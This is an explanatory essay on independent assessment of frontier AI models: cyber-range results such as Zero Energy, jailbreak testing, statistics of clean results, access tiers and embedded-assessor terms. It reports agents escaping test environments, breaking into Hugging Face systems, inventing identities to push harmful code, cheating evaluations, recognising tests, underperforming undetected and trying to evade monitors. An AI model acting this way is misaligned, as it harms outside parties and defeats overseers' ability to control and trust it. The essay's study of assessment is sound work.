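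One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network. Models got further as AISI raised their budget, which went up to 100 million tokens per attempt (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). Claude Mythos Preview finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

In February 2026, AISI estimated the trend in models' hacking ability from tests that limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. When GPT-6.2 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network later that year, its median run used 73.1 million tokens, about 29 times that limit. Under the February limit, it would almost certainly have failed.

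Weak elicitation makes a model look safer than it is. Success on a task proves that the model can do it, but failure may mean only that the assessor stopped too early or supplied poor tools, or that the model deliberately underperformed. A low score therefore needs more explanation than a high one.

Results from two assessors of GPT-6 Astra illustrate the problem. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges that involve finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on the medium ones and from 17% to 39% on the hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" tier. In AISI's tests, however, Astra took over a hardened network in every run it completed. The tasks were different, so the results do not contradict each other, but Astra's failure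 on the Elite challenges did not show that well-defended targets were out of its reach.

### A worked example: Zero Energy

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) describes the institute's hardest hacking test to date. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. AISI spent five months building it with help from the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design. The range imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate sets of Windows systems for its offices, network managers and researchers. It has many of the defences a careful company would have, such as encrypted or signed internal traffic and a dedicated workstation for administrators.

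Unlike earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no route planted by its builders for the model to find, so nobody knew in advance whether a way in existed. Each model began on an ordinary attacker's computer, connected to the network but without any passwords. It was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
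|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No successful run | No successful run |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

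The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is the strongest part of the result. All three models attacked the same range with their hacking safeguards off, so an easy network alone cannot explain why both Astra models succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models also did original research, forming hypotheses about how the defences worked, testing them with experiments, and building or repairing their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

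Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence of reliability, but it only supports a success rate of at least 78% under the test's conditions. If the true rate were 78%, all twelve runs would still succeed about one time in 20.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several ways in which those conditions differed from a real attack. The computers ran automated protection, but no human or AI security team was monitoring them. AISI had turned off a Windows feature that isolates login secrets, because it worked badly inside the simulation. The systems also lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The public versions of these models have safeguards and monitoring, which an attacker would have to defeat first.

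A setup error also helped the models. AISI meant them to start outside the network and break into its outward-facing computers first, but a misconfigured router let them disguise their connections as coming from inside and reach the protected systems directly. AISI describes this as starting from "assumed compromise". The test therefore shows what the models can do once they have a foothold, even without a login, but not that they can get that foothold. Attackers can get a foothold in other ways, such as tricking an employee, but those take work and can fail.

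Other conditions probably made the test harder than real life. The models had no internet access and no human to steer them, and AISI thinks better supporting software or a bigger budget could improve the results. The simulated company had no staff to deceive and none of the forgotten old machines many real companies have. AISI called the findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That fairly describes the models' skill, but it is a less accurate description of the chance that a real attack would succeed, because a working security team would have had a median of 15 hours to notice the intruder.

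Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees, he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

The five months and the $168 may be the most useful figures for anyone designing an assessment. Twelve runs at that median cost come to about $2,000 and take only a few days if the assessor can run them side by side. The slow and expensive part is building a test that is hard enough, and that work has to start before the developer hands over the model. AISI published this result almost three months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If British law had required an assessment before that release, the assessor would probably have had to rely on easier tests.

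### Testing the safeguards

A capability test with the safeguards off shows how much harm could follow if they failed. The assessor also has to find out how hard it is to make them fail. For this, the assessor needs access to the product as customers will use it, with its filters and monitoring running, and a clear statement from the developer of what the safeguards should block.

The main method is to look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Assessors can quickly count how often a model refuses single harmful requests, but a patient attacker will keep trying. In a paper published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic argued that single-request tests may not reveal how models behave in real use, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may answer well at first,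 then give harmful help after the user slowly changes the context or rephrases the request several times. An assessor therefore has to test long conversations, which take people or other models much longer to produce and judge.

Safeguards can also differ between users. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from people it has flagged as potentially high risk. An assessor who tests only from a flagged account would overestimate the protection against a new, unflagged attacker. OpenAI judges Astra much more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and jailbreak attempts by people inside and outside the company.

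The search for jailbreaks has no natural end, because another hour might turn up one that the previous hundred missed. An assessor can still report the hours and skill that each successful jailbreak took, which is more informative about the protection than a pass or fail result.

Even good safeguards only protect for a limited time. Haigh expects that during 2027, models that anyone can download, and whose safeguards users can remove, will match Astra's hacking ability. An assessor can reasonably treat strong safeguards as a way to delay harm while hospitals and utilities repair their systems. Whether the delay is long enough depends on how fast those organisations act, which the assessor cannot test.

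### Examining the model's own conduct

Besides testing for misuse by people with bad intentions, assessors look for harmful things a model does without being asked. This requires complete logs of the model's actions, people or software able to read them, and tasks long and hard enough that the model might take shortcuts.

Between July 25 and 28, 2026, AISI compared two hacking ranges, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' hacking filters and given the agents live internet access so they could download tools. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

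The worst of these actions was one agent's attempt to get harmful code accepted into a piece of open-source software. The agent invented several online identities and used them to pressure the software's maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

The two Sol actions came from a single run, so the other nine affected runs involved Mythos 5. That is about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with one of Sol's 35. The runs were connected, which makes the gap weaker evidence of a difference between the models. Most of the actions came from one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left online.

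AISI traced the behaviour partly to its own test design. Some task instructions contained an error that made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules, and none included rules for using the internet. But agents also went outside the exercise in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it within the rules. This suggests a real tendency in the model as well as a bad test. AISI was not monitoring the test as it ran, and noticed the behaviour only because its general security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network.

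### When a model can tell that it is in a test

How a model behaves in a test is good evidence of how it will behave in use only if it treats the two alike. In April 2026 AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated environment and tried to conceal from the agent where it was running. According to a summary by AISI, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This shows that a capable agent can collect the clues it would need to recognise a test, though not that the agent behaved differently as a result.

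A model can also mistake the real world for a simulation. The model in Irregular's exercise attacked a real website as though it were part of the simulation, and AISI called the evidence mixed on how far the agents in its July runs had treated the outside world as fictional. An assessor must therefore consider that a model that behaves badly may be playing along with an exercise, and that one that behaves well may be doing so because it is being observed. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could underperform undetected when told to do so.

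Assessors can reduce the problem with more realistic environments, and deeper access lets them look at a model's written reasoning and internal workings. They can also test the monitoring system instead of the model, so that the result depends less on whether the model knows it is being watched. In October 2026, OpenAI described how it replayed recorded and simulated incidents to its monitors, including attempts by agents to evade or disable them.

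### How much a clean result can prove

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on each trial, and that the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean trials, an assessor can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 100. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence takes about 30,000 clean trials. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, about 1 in 20 such series would still come out clean.

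A failure rate of 1 in 10,000 isn't especially low for a popular product, because a model that carried out a million tasks a day would fail 100 times a day. Repeating a long test many times is also expensive. At the median cost and time of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on Zero Energy, 30,000 runs would cost about $5 million and take 53 years of computer time, although an assessor could run many at once. In practice assessors run tens of long trials, so the formula gives little reassurance. If a model failed Zero Energy 12 times out of 12, its true success rate could still be as high as 22%.

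The formula also holds only under conditions that recent tests have broken. The trials must be independent, but agents in AISI's tests reused what earlier agents had left behind. The assessor must notice every failure, but when Anthropic contacted organisations that its models had reached during tests, two had not detected anything. The trials must also resemble real use. In 2026, AISI found actions outside the exercise in about 1 run in 12, while Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 hacking tests found three cases of models reaching real systems, or about 1 in 47,000. The two sets of tests used different models, tasks and definitions, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so neither figure is the rate to expect in customers' use.

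The formula does not apply to attackers, because they do not pick prompts at random. A jailbreak that works for one prompt in a million would almost never appear in random trials, but an attacker who finds that prompt can use it every time.

These limits affect the assessment of rare failures more than that of common abilities. A handful of successes is enough to show that a model can do something, and at Zero Energy one would have been informative. To show that a model will almost never do something, an assessor needs either an enormous number of realistic trials or some other reason for confidence, such as a barrier that works whatever the model does. A safety case combines the two kinds of evidence.

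### Reporting and retesting

The assessor's report should make clear what the result depends on. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard structure covering the scope, level of confidence, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. AISI's account of Zero Energy is a good model in one respect, because it reports the setup error and the disabled Windows protection alongside the main result.

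Some errors in an assessment are discovered only later. Several of Irregular's clients disclosed incidents, which Irregular traced to a single problem in one test scenario. The SC Media commentary *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that clients should be able to find out months afterwards whether a faulty set-up affected their own tests. The assessor would therefore have to record which version ran with which configuration. A regulator that relied on a report would need the same right, since it might have allowed a release based on a faulty test.

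Reporting can be quick when the matter is urgent. AISI found its incident on July 28, told OpenAI on August 3 and published its account within about a day. It then stopped its highest-risk hacking tests for about two months while it tightened internet access and built live monitoring, and resumed most testing around October 1, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If a law had made release depend on one assessor, that pause would have delayed every developer. With several assessors, developers could have gone to another, though perhaps one with weaker precautions.

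After release, the developer keeps changing the model, its tools and its safeguards. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in spring 2026 a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. With ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint also solved Cooling Tower, an industrial-control range that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. The median cost of taking over Zero Energy was about 60% lower with GPT-6.2 Astra than with GPT-6 Astra. A developer might have presented either change as a minor update, and the newer Mythos checkpoint kept the name Claude Mythos Preview.

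Full retesting after every change would be impractical, so assessors need rules for what to repeat. Regression testing, in which the developer or assessor reruns attacks that once worked, takes the least effort but cannot find new weaknesses. OpenAI used it to check that Astra resisted jailbreaks from earlier rounds. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Under this rule, a finding that Heron cannot break into hardened networks might lapse when the developer gives it better tools or raises its token limit.

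The tests also become outdated. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task that models could complete reliably had been doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. A model solved Zero Energy, a test that AISI expected to last well beyond 2026, the first time AISI used it.

### Is "before release" early enough?

The most serious known incidents of 2026 happened before release, while developers and assessors were measuring how dangerous the models were.

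OpenAI's incident began in training. In May 2026, according to the company's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, agents started leaving messages for one another on an internal server meant to supply them with software. Some also gained internet access that OpenAI had not authorised, and an internal team noticed part of this. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert during a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later the agents' activity knocked the server offline. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests on July 7.

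From July 8, agents in those tests used a different flaw in the same software to reach the internet, where they looked for material that would help them solve their exercises. Between July 11 and 13 they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on July 19 and disclosed the incident on July 21. *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) described the incident that day as an attempt to cheat on an evaluation.

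Anthropic's incidents were smaller. The company reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which models reached real systems from test environments that outside firms had supplied. In one, a model published a malicious software package to a public registry, and real computers downloaded and ran it.

A duty to assess models before release would not have covered the main model in the OpenAI incident, a research prototype that the company never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved, so a size threshold would not have singled it out either. Assessment before release is well timed for misuse by customers, who cannot misuse a model they don't have, but it comes too late for harm that a model causes inside the company. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for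 frontier AI development* (October 2026) acknowledges that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

One alternative is to assess before training. No model exists at that point, so the assessor would have to predict the model's abilities, and recent predictions have been poor. AISI's revised doubling time and its forecast for Zero Energy both underestimated progress. But an assessor can check how the company will contain the model, including who can stop a run and whether anyone is watching the agents. Voluntary guidance that US agencies published on October 16, 2026 takes this approach. It asks companies to start or resume training runs and tests only if senior leaders are satisfied with the risk, and to have outside auditors assess their controls and monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

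A second possibility is to assess models before internal use. OpenAI now requires a model to pass a check before staff can use it, but the company runs the check itself. An outside assessment at that stage would have examined Heron before its six weeks of unexamined use. However, developers build many experimental models that never become products. Weeks of outside testing for each would slow research heavily and take up the time of scarce assessors, so a law would probably have to limit the duty to models above some level of ability. Someone would first have to measure that ability, which is the step that went wrong at OpenAI. Whoever runs the tests, the containment has to be sound before the first dangerous one.

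Continuous assessment avoids the need to choose a single time for the review. Brundage and colleagues propose that assessors examine slow-changing things, such as management and safety culture, at intervals, review the company again after a release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for whatever changes daily. The OpenAI incident is the best argument for this approach, because the warning signs built up over two months and the company has acknowledged that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. Several teams had some of the information, but the leaders responsible for responding did not see its significance. An outsider reading the same logs might have connected the warning signs, or might have agreed with the staff who thought the test could continue.

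Continuous assessment is also the most demanding option. Assessors need lasting access to the company's systems, which is a security risk, and they have time to grow close to the people they are assessing. A less demanding combination would be for outsiders to check containment and monitoring before a developer trains or tests its most capable models, and to examine misuse and safeguards fully in the weeks before release. Under that arrangement, an outsider could have questioned OpenAI's decision to resume testing on July 7, but would have needed the power to stop the tests to be sure of having any effect.

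## What does full access mean, and what has it revealed?

Full access goes beyond the public product to include the model without safeguards, its internals, its training records, and the developer's documents, systems and staff. An outsider using only OpenAI's products, for example, could not have learned of its decision to restart its hacking tests on July 7, let alone challenged it. Developers seldom grant full access, so readers of any assessment need to know which parts the assessor had.

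### Six layers of access

| Layer | What the assessor gets | A question that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | The model as customers use it, with filters and monitoring running | Can an ordinary user get past the safeguards? |
| Model without safeguards | A version that does not refuse, with the filters off | What could the model do for a thief who removed its protections? |
| Probabilities and reasoning text | The likelihood of each possible next token, and the model's unedited working | Did the model write that it thought it was in a test? |
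| Weights, activations and fine-tuning | The numbers inside the model, and the means to train it further | Does the model have an ability that no prompt has brought out? |
| Training data and records | What the model learned from, in which runs, with how much computing power | Did the model practise on the test questions? |
| Internal documents, systems and staff | Logs, decision records, monitoring tools and interviews | Did staff use the model before anyone had tested it? |

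A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Suppose Heron, the invented model, refuses a dangerous request in all 300 trials. It could still comply almost 1 time in 100. An assessor who can see the probabilities might find that the word that would begin a helpful reply has a 1-in-5,000 chance of appearing. Over a million such requests, it would appear about 200 times. This figure is only a lead to investigate, because Heron might begin helpfully and then refuse, or begin a harmful answer with some other word.

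Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and customers often see only a summary of it. The raw text can contain a remark that a task looks artificial, or a plan to do badly on purpose. The absence of such passages is weaker evidence than their presence, since a model may act on something it did not write down.

Weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and activations are the values a model computes from them as it processes an input. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. If Heron does badly at a laboratory task and fine-tuning on a few hundred examples brings it to an expert's level, most of the knowledge was probably already in the weights. A thief with a copy of the weights could do the same fine-tuning, so an assessor who cannot try it has to guess how much a theft would matter.

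Training records help assessors interpret a model's test scores. A model that gets 90% on questions it practised on may do far worse on new ones, and assessors can't tell from the score alone whether it had practised. The records can also show whether training rewarded the model for bad habits, such as passing a test by tampering with it.

### Why outputs alone are not enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying on outputs alone. An assessor who can only enter inputs and read outputs can test only a tiny share of possible prompts, and has little basis for predicting how the model would respond to the rest. The assessor also can't always tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. When a model fails a test, its outputs rarely show why, so the developer may correct the response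 to one prompt without fixing the underlying fault.

With the weights, an assessor can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output, and use those calculations to search for a working jailbreak instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues also want assessors to see material outside the model, such as code, data and documentation, to help them work out where to look.

The case for deeper access is weaker for some questions than for others. Most attackers have only the public product, so tests through that product match most real attacks. Outputs alone can also prove that a model is dangerous. To show that both Astra models could take over a hardened network, AISI needed only versions with the hacking safeguards turned off. Methods for interpreting activations are also immature, so an assessor with the weights might still be unable to say what a model is trying to do. The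 case for deeper access is strongest when a model looks safe, and it has become stronger since 2024 because models now recognise tests more often.

### How much a reader must take on trust

Brundage and colleagues grade audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusion. At every level, the reader still has to accept something without proof.

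| Level | Duration and access | What the reader must still accept | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months; several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | The company's statements are broadly true | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; some model internals, samples of logs, safety and incident records, interviews | The samples are typical, and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
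| AAL-3, high | Years; all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | The monitoring works as intended, and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; hardware checks, tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections, several independent teams | Nobody has found a wholly new way to cheat, and well-studied cryptography is sound | Several million dollars a year |

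Suppose Heron's developer is also secretly training a more dangerous model. An AAL-1 auditor spends three weeks with Heron and truthfully reports finding nothing alarming, but the report covers only Heron. An AAL-2 auditor reruns some of the company's own tests, checks that the audited version of Heron is the one customers use, and reads a sample of decision records. That would expose careless testing or cherry-picked results, but it would reveal the second model only if one of those records mentioned it.

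An AAL-3 auditor would check the company's use of computing power. Suppose its chips could have carried out 5 × 10^27 operations in a year, but its records account for only 4.8 × 10^27. The missing 2 × 10^26 is twice the 10^26 threshold in several US laws, so the gap could hide a frontier model. Idle chips might explain it, but the company would have to show that. An AAL-3 auditor still relies on the records and monitoring equipment being genuine. AAL-4 is for cases where a reader of the audit suspects that the company, or a government behind it, would forge them. Brundage and colleagues envision using it, for example, to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

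They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-2 could be ready by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, but only with heavy investment. By their loose estimates, an AAL-2 audit could cost as much as the largest fine Illinois can impose for a first violation, so the fine alone gives a company little reason to buy a thorough audit.

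The deepest assessments that developers have allowed so far come closest to AAL-2. Assessors spent weeks or months inside the companies, read internal records and interviewed staff, but the companies decided what to show them.

### What deep access has found

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning text, so that it could assess the risk from AI agents working inside the companies. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions except in the passages it marked. Later assessments examined single companies in more depth, but the public learned a smaller share of what the assessors had seen.

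One external review tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. From July 21 to August 11, 2026, an employee of METR and an employee of Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, looked for weaknesses in it. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that the pair could read OpenAI's internal code and documentation and the monitors' instructions and settings, and that they interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers. They found several new weaknesses. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI told them it had since fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

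No test of a finished model could have produced that finding, because the weaknesses were in the company's system for monitoring models. The finding applies to that system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding the system during the review. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The assessors had agreed not to independently disclose what OpenAI redacted.

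Deep access is less useful without enough time to use it. After the Hugging Face incident, two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated at OpenAI. They initially had two days on site and eventually had six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers." One investigator, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident. Investigators working this way can report what they found with some confidence, but they have a weak basis for saying they missed nothing.

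METR had 11 weeks to study how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The speed-up matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to prepare for each new model. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks have grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change, and attributed most of it to AI.

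Some of the evidence was available only inside Anthropic. METR learned of three unreleased models that the company had finished training between July and October. Staff who used the most capable one reported being about 12 times as productive with it as without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The 12-fold figure came from informal polls and interviews, and people judge their own productivity poorly, so the benchmark trend is better evidence of the speed-up.

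Access to documents also let METR compare two versions of one report. In the public version, from August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not doubled its speed. The private version gave a central estimate just below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic thought this estimate was probably too high but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was defensible, but readers would not have guessed from it how close to a doubling Anthropic thought the speed-up was. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

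Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, and its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it. Another expert might have interpreted it differently, but nobody outside the two organisations can check.

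Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his defence that the details are commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, adding to the risk METR was worried about. This argument has some merit, but it also means that the public may hear less about a risk as assessors learn more about what drives it.

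### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to bring in embedded assessors, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in response. Amodei had said that assessors should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, quoted people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over what assessors could publish as late as October 5. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

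The terms that followed differ considerably. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describe Anthropic's. Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the assessors at OpenAI, published their own accounts in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

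| | METR at Anthropic (October 2026) | Apollo Research at OpenAI (November 2026) | Transluce at OpenAI (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six staff with office space and company hardware | Six staff for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
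| Access | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models, some unreleased, with training data and records of flagged behaviour | A handful of models, at least one internal, with raw reasoning text, selected tests and safety case documents |
| Limits | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons | OpenAI decides on each request for more |
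| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share as with a colleague | Pre-approved staff; OpenAI must join in before substantive talks with others | Pre-approved staff |
| Publication | No veto; redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, which METR may dispute publicly | Public reports; may explain the limits of its work | Editorial control, but redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

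OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also names METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. METR will assess alignment and monitoring around OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. This work is useful but closer to engineering help than to independent scrutiny. OpenAI may ask its assessors to delay publication. A delay could give it time to fix a weakness before attackers read about it, but could also hold back a finding until after a model is released.

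Transluce wrote that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. The rule against publishing results on internal-only models may be the most serious restriction, because the worst known incident of 2026 mainly involved a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report, so someone outside the company's management will read about those models. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, and the agreement does not entitle any regulator to the report.

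Critics focused on the assessors' access to staff. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said assessors learn about their blind spots from interviews. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Anthropic had also acknowledged the lack of standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors and their planned work, because OpenAI had invited them voluntarily, but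 concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise.

OpenAI has also dismissed staff who say they were fired for their contact with assessors, which OpenAI denies. Outsiders cannot easily settle the dispute because the evidence is in personnel files and private messages. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, other employees may now hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward, and an approved list makes it easy for a manager to see who has been talking. The day before Anthropic announced its terms, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would remove part of that pressure.

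Anthropic's terms are more generous, but they apply to only one assessor. The company is setting up three tiers of assessors. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Those in the highest tier have METR's employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is in the lowest tier.

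Anthropic compares its embedded assessors to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that banks must accept the examiners, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement. Future management could presumably end the arrangement.

### The security objection

Developers have a serious reason to limit access. A thief who stole a copy of a frontier model could remove its safeguards, so an assessment that led to a theft could do more harm than it prevented. Attackers also target assessors. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and ran up a large bill on it, and that in May others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint it had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, and it treated both events as near-misses.

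Full access could also expose trade secrets. A small number of assessors work for several competing developers, and they could carry what they learn about one company's training methods to the next. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR for this reason, though the company will generally try to share it after an internal review when the stakes justify that. Privacy laws also limit who may see some training data, and export controls may bar foreign nationals from some information.

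Industry raised the same objection to the EU's code of practice, which expects developers to give outside evaluators adequate access. When Google signed the Code in July 2025, Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could chill AI development in Europe. His complaint also covered copyright and slow approvals.

Other industries routinely let outsiders see secrets of comparable value. Companies show their financial records to auditors, and buyers inspect a firm's confidential records before a merger. AI developers have begun to use the same methods, each of which has a drawback for the assessor.

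In an on-site review, the assessor works at the developer's premises on the developer's computers, so that nothing sensitive leaves the building. During the review of OpenAI's monitoring, OpenAI's staff accompanied the two assessors, who used company-issued devices that stayed on site. This protects secrets well, but the developer can see what the assessors are looking at, and staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague. Assessors also lose their usual tools unless they negotiate to use them, as Transluce did for some of its own. Brundage and colleagues want secure test environments that stop the developer from observing or influencing tests, which is harder to achieve when the developer's staff accompany the assessors.

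A secure enclave is a sealed area of a processor that keeps data unreadable even to whoever runs the machine. The developer sends in its encrypted weights and the assessor sends in encrypted test questions. Each releases its key only after the hardware has proved that it is running the program they agreed on, and only the agreed results come out. The assessor never sees the weights, and the developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train a model to pass them. The nonprofit OpenMined has tried this with Anthropic and AISI on Nvidia chips, but only with small systems that were not in production. Enclaves also suit fixed tests better than exploration, because an assessor who wants to follow up on something odd must first agree on a new program with the developer. They cannot replace interviews.

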